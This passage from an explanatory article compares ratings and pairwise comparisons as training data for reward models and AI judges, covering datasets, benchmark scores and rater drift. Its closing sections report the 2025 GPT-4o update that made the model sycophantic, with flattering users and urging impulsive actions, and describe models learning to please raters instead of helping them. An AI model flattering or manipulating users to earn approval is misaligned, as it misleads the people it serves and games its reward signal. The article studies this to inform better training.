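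Here, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated closely (0.90) with the stated strength of preference. But when two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point scale evidently missed small differences that the raters could see.

The agreement was much higher than in Bansal and colleagues' study partly because of the procedure. The same people gave both labels, one after the other and with both answers in view, so they could adjust one answer's rating to fit the other's. The ratings were therefore not absolute in the sense that a voter's grades should be. The researchers also kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs on which even those differed widely. This raised a measure of agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.84, and excluding pairs with no overall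 preference raised it to 0.88.

The researchers trained reward models on these labels and tested whether the models could pick the better answer in each of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs.

| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, counting strong preferences two or three times | 92.7 |
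| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well as long as training used the strength of each preference. Combining them did better still, and a further adjustment to the combined model brought its score to 94.1. The benefit of combining them fits the pattern in the labels, where comparisons distinguished between answers with tied ratings. Converting ratings into comparisons gave worse early results than using comparisons people made directly.

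But the test checks only the order of two answers to one prompt. It doesn't show whether the steps between ratings are equal, or whether ratings correctly measure improvements across prompts, which was Whitfill and Slocum's concern about comparisons.

Ratings did have one practical advantage. The reward model trained on them gave scores roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 meant "perfectly helpful" and 3 "mostly helpful". The best model trained with comparisons scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and its scores had no fixed level for any prompt. A developer who wants to discard all answers below a certain standard therefore needs ratings, or at least some fixed reference.

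### More recent datasets

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's next dataset, for which over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs of answers on the same scale of strength. The prompts cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Reward models trained on parts of this dataset did better than one trained on the earlier comparisons, scoring up to 82.4% against 77.3% on RM-Bench, a harder test in which the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word.

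People can also use a comparison scale differently. For general, scientific and programming questions, the most common judgement was that one answer was "better". For multilingual questions, judgements clustered around no overall preference, and annotators more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies supplying the annotators may have trained them differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The company whose annotators gave the stronger judgements had also supplied those for HelpSteer2, where judgements clustered around no preference, which counts against the first. The programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, which counts against the second. A developer who counts "better" as twice "slightly better" can't assume that both groups of annotators meant the same thing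 by those labels.

The training results are another reason to be cautious about tests of reward models. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train the same chatbot, then measured how it did on Arena-Hard, where an AI model judges the answers.

| Reward model used | Its score on RM-Bench | Chatbot's score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.4 |
| Trained on multilingual comparisons | 82.4 | 69.8 |
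| Trained on English and programming comparisons | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| Older model, trained on HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best test score produced the weakest improvement. Style may be part of the reason. The second model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when the wrong answer was longer than the right one, while the multilingual model's fell by only 6. If the AI judge on Arena-Hard also gives long answers higher scores, it would reward a chatbot for a bias that RM-Bench penalises. The three training runs also used different prompts. Still, a difference of 0.3 points between ratings and comparisons on RewardBench is very weak evidence about which would train a better chatbot.

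Other researchers collect ratings but train on comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had scientists each score five research hypotheses written by AI. It then converted the scores into comparisons between hypotheses judged by the same scientist, which removed differences in how harshly scientists scored. On new examples, the best reward model picked the higher-scored hypothesis about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The low accuracy may be due as much to the difficulty of predicting scientists' opinions of new ideas as to any information lost by dropping the scores.

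### AI judges that score and AI judges that compare

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges and face the same choice of format. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, calls judges that score answers individually "pointwise" and those that choose between two answers "pairwise". It recommends pointwise judges when each answer needs its own score and pairwise judges when the relative order matters more.

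Scoring 64 answers takes 64 judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016, although a knockout tournament would find a winner in 63. A judge that compares two answers can also favour the one it reads first, which can't happen if it sees one answer at a time. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. But when GPT-3.5 scored answers, it gave most of them a 5 or 6, which left 57% of pairs tied.

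In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, language-model judges that compared two answers did worse than reward models that scored each answer separately. The best judge scored 90.0 on RewardBench, and the reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The researchers suspect that comparing is harder for the models because they have to evaluate both answers and then decide between them. If so, the models differ from the people in Shah and colleagues' experiment, who could compare distances they couldn't estimate. But the training set had fewer than 7,000 examples, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that other data could lead to a different conclusion.

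Newer judges write a critique of an answer before giving it a numerical score. Wang and colleagues trained a model to do this. The best such models reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best conventional reward models. Averaging 32 scores from the same judge for each answer raised the best figures to 85.5% and 78.6%. This presumably helps because when a judge alternates between two scores, the average falls between them, which breaks ties.

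This is good evidence that scoring judges can be accurate, but it doesn't show that scoring is better than comparing. The newer judges started from a different language model, one already trained to reason at length, and the method had failed when the researchers started from the model behind their conventional reward models. The critiques may account for the improvement. With them, each judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation, so Wang and colleagues consider such judges impractical for most training and better suited to small evaluations.

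### Ratings that fall as the system improves

All these datasets contain ratings of a fixed set of answers, but when people keep rating a system during training, their standards may change as the system does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) showed that whether people gave an AI learner positive or negative feedback for a decision depended partly on how the learner was currently behaving. A trainer can therefore praise a decision when the learner is a beginner and criticize the same decision once the learner usually does better.

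Suppose a chatbot's answers have an average quality of 4 in the first month of training, 6 in the second and 8 in the third. Raters start out accurate but gradually come to expect more, and deduct the whole of the improvement from every rating:

rating = quality − (current average − 4)

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Rating of an average answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
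| Rating of an answer of quality 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Rating of an answer of quality 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The average rating stays at 4, so a developer who tracks it will see no progress even though quality has doubled. Training a reward model on all the labels together causes a worse problem. An answer of quality 6 from the first month has a higher rating than an answer of quality 8 from the third, so the model would learn to score some of the chatbot's old answers above better new ones.

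The order can reverse even if raters adjust only partly. If they deduct a fraction w of the improvement, the late answer gets 8 − 4w and the early one still gets 6, so the late answer is rated lower when w is above one half. The range-frequency model would predict some such adjustment.

MacGlashan and colleagues responded by designing COACH, a learning method that interprets feedback as a judgement of how a decision compares with the learner's current behaviour. The shift does no harm to this method, because a learner that updates immediately needs only the difference between the answers, and in any one month of the example the better answer still leads by 2 points. The shift becomes a problem when a system stores the ratings and later treats them all as points on one scale.

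A developer who wants to pool ratings from different months can include the same few answers in every month's batch. If one of them gets a 6 in the first month and a 2 in the third, the raters' standard has risen by 4 points, and adding 4 to the third month's ratings corrects for it. This works if raters have shifted every rating by the same amount and don't recognise the repeated answers. If the developer used an AI judge and left it unchanged, its standard wouldn't rise as answers improved, but any faults it had would also remain.

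Comparing answers from the same month also avoids the problem, because the deduction applies equally to both answers. But comparisons become harder if the system's answers grow more alike as it improves. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that labels for very similar pairs can be noisy and expensive.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Companies can collect ratings on a far larger scale by asking users to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Each click rates one answer, usually without another to compare it with. But the user may be reporting something other than the answer's quality.

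On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

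OpenAI's account of this case is more cautious than the common claim that thumbs-up data made the chatbot sycophantic. It lists several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The thumbs-up data was one of these changes, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the effect it caused. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). It called this an early assessment. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

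If the changes did work in combination, each may have no definite share of the blame. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 1.2 points. With any two of the changes, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6. Removing any one change would have prevented the problem, and testing each change by itself would have found nothing wrong.

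Clicks could still contribute, because a user who hears that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up straight away and discover only months later that the plan was bad. Users can also reward an answer for agreeing with them, and those who click may differ from those who don't. OpenAI describes the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up seems harder to interpret, since users can give one to a correct answer or a pleasing one.

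An earlier attempt to learn from users' ratings failed for what seems to be a different reason. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an online shop that had collected 148,000 five-star ratings for the translations of about 70,000 product titles. Training on the ratings gave disappointing results, which the researchers blamed on unreliable judgements, so they used signals from how people used the shop's search instead. Random errors like these average out as more people rate each item, but if users systematically reward flattery, collecting more ratings won't correct that bias.

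Testers of a new model can also miss the problem if they rely on user feedback. In trials with small groups of users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up would tend to do well on thumbs ratings whether its answers had become more helpful or merely more agreeable. Side-by-side comparisons may not reveal the difference either, because a user who enjoys flattery may well choose the flattering answer.
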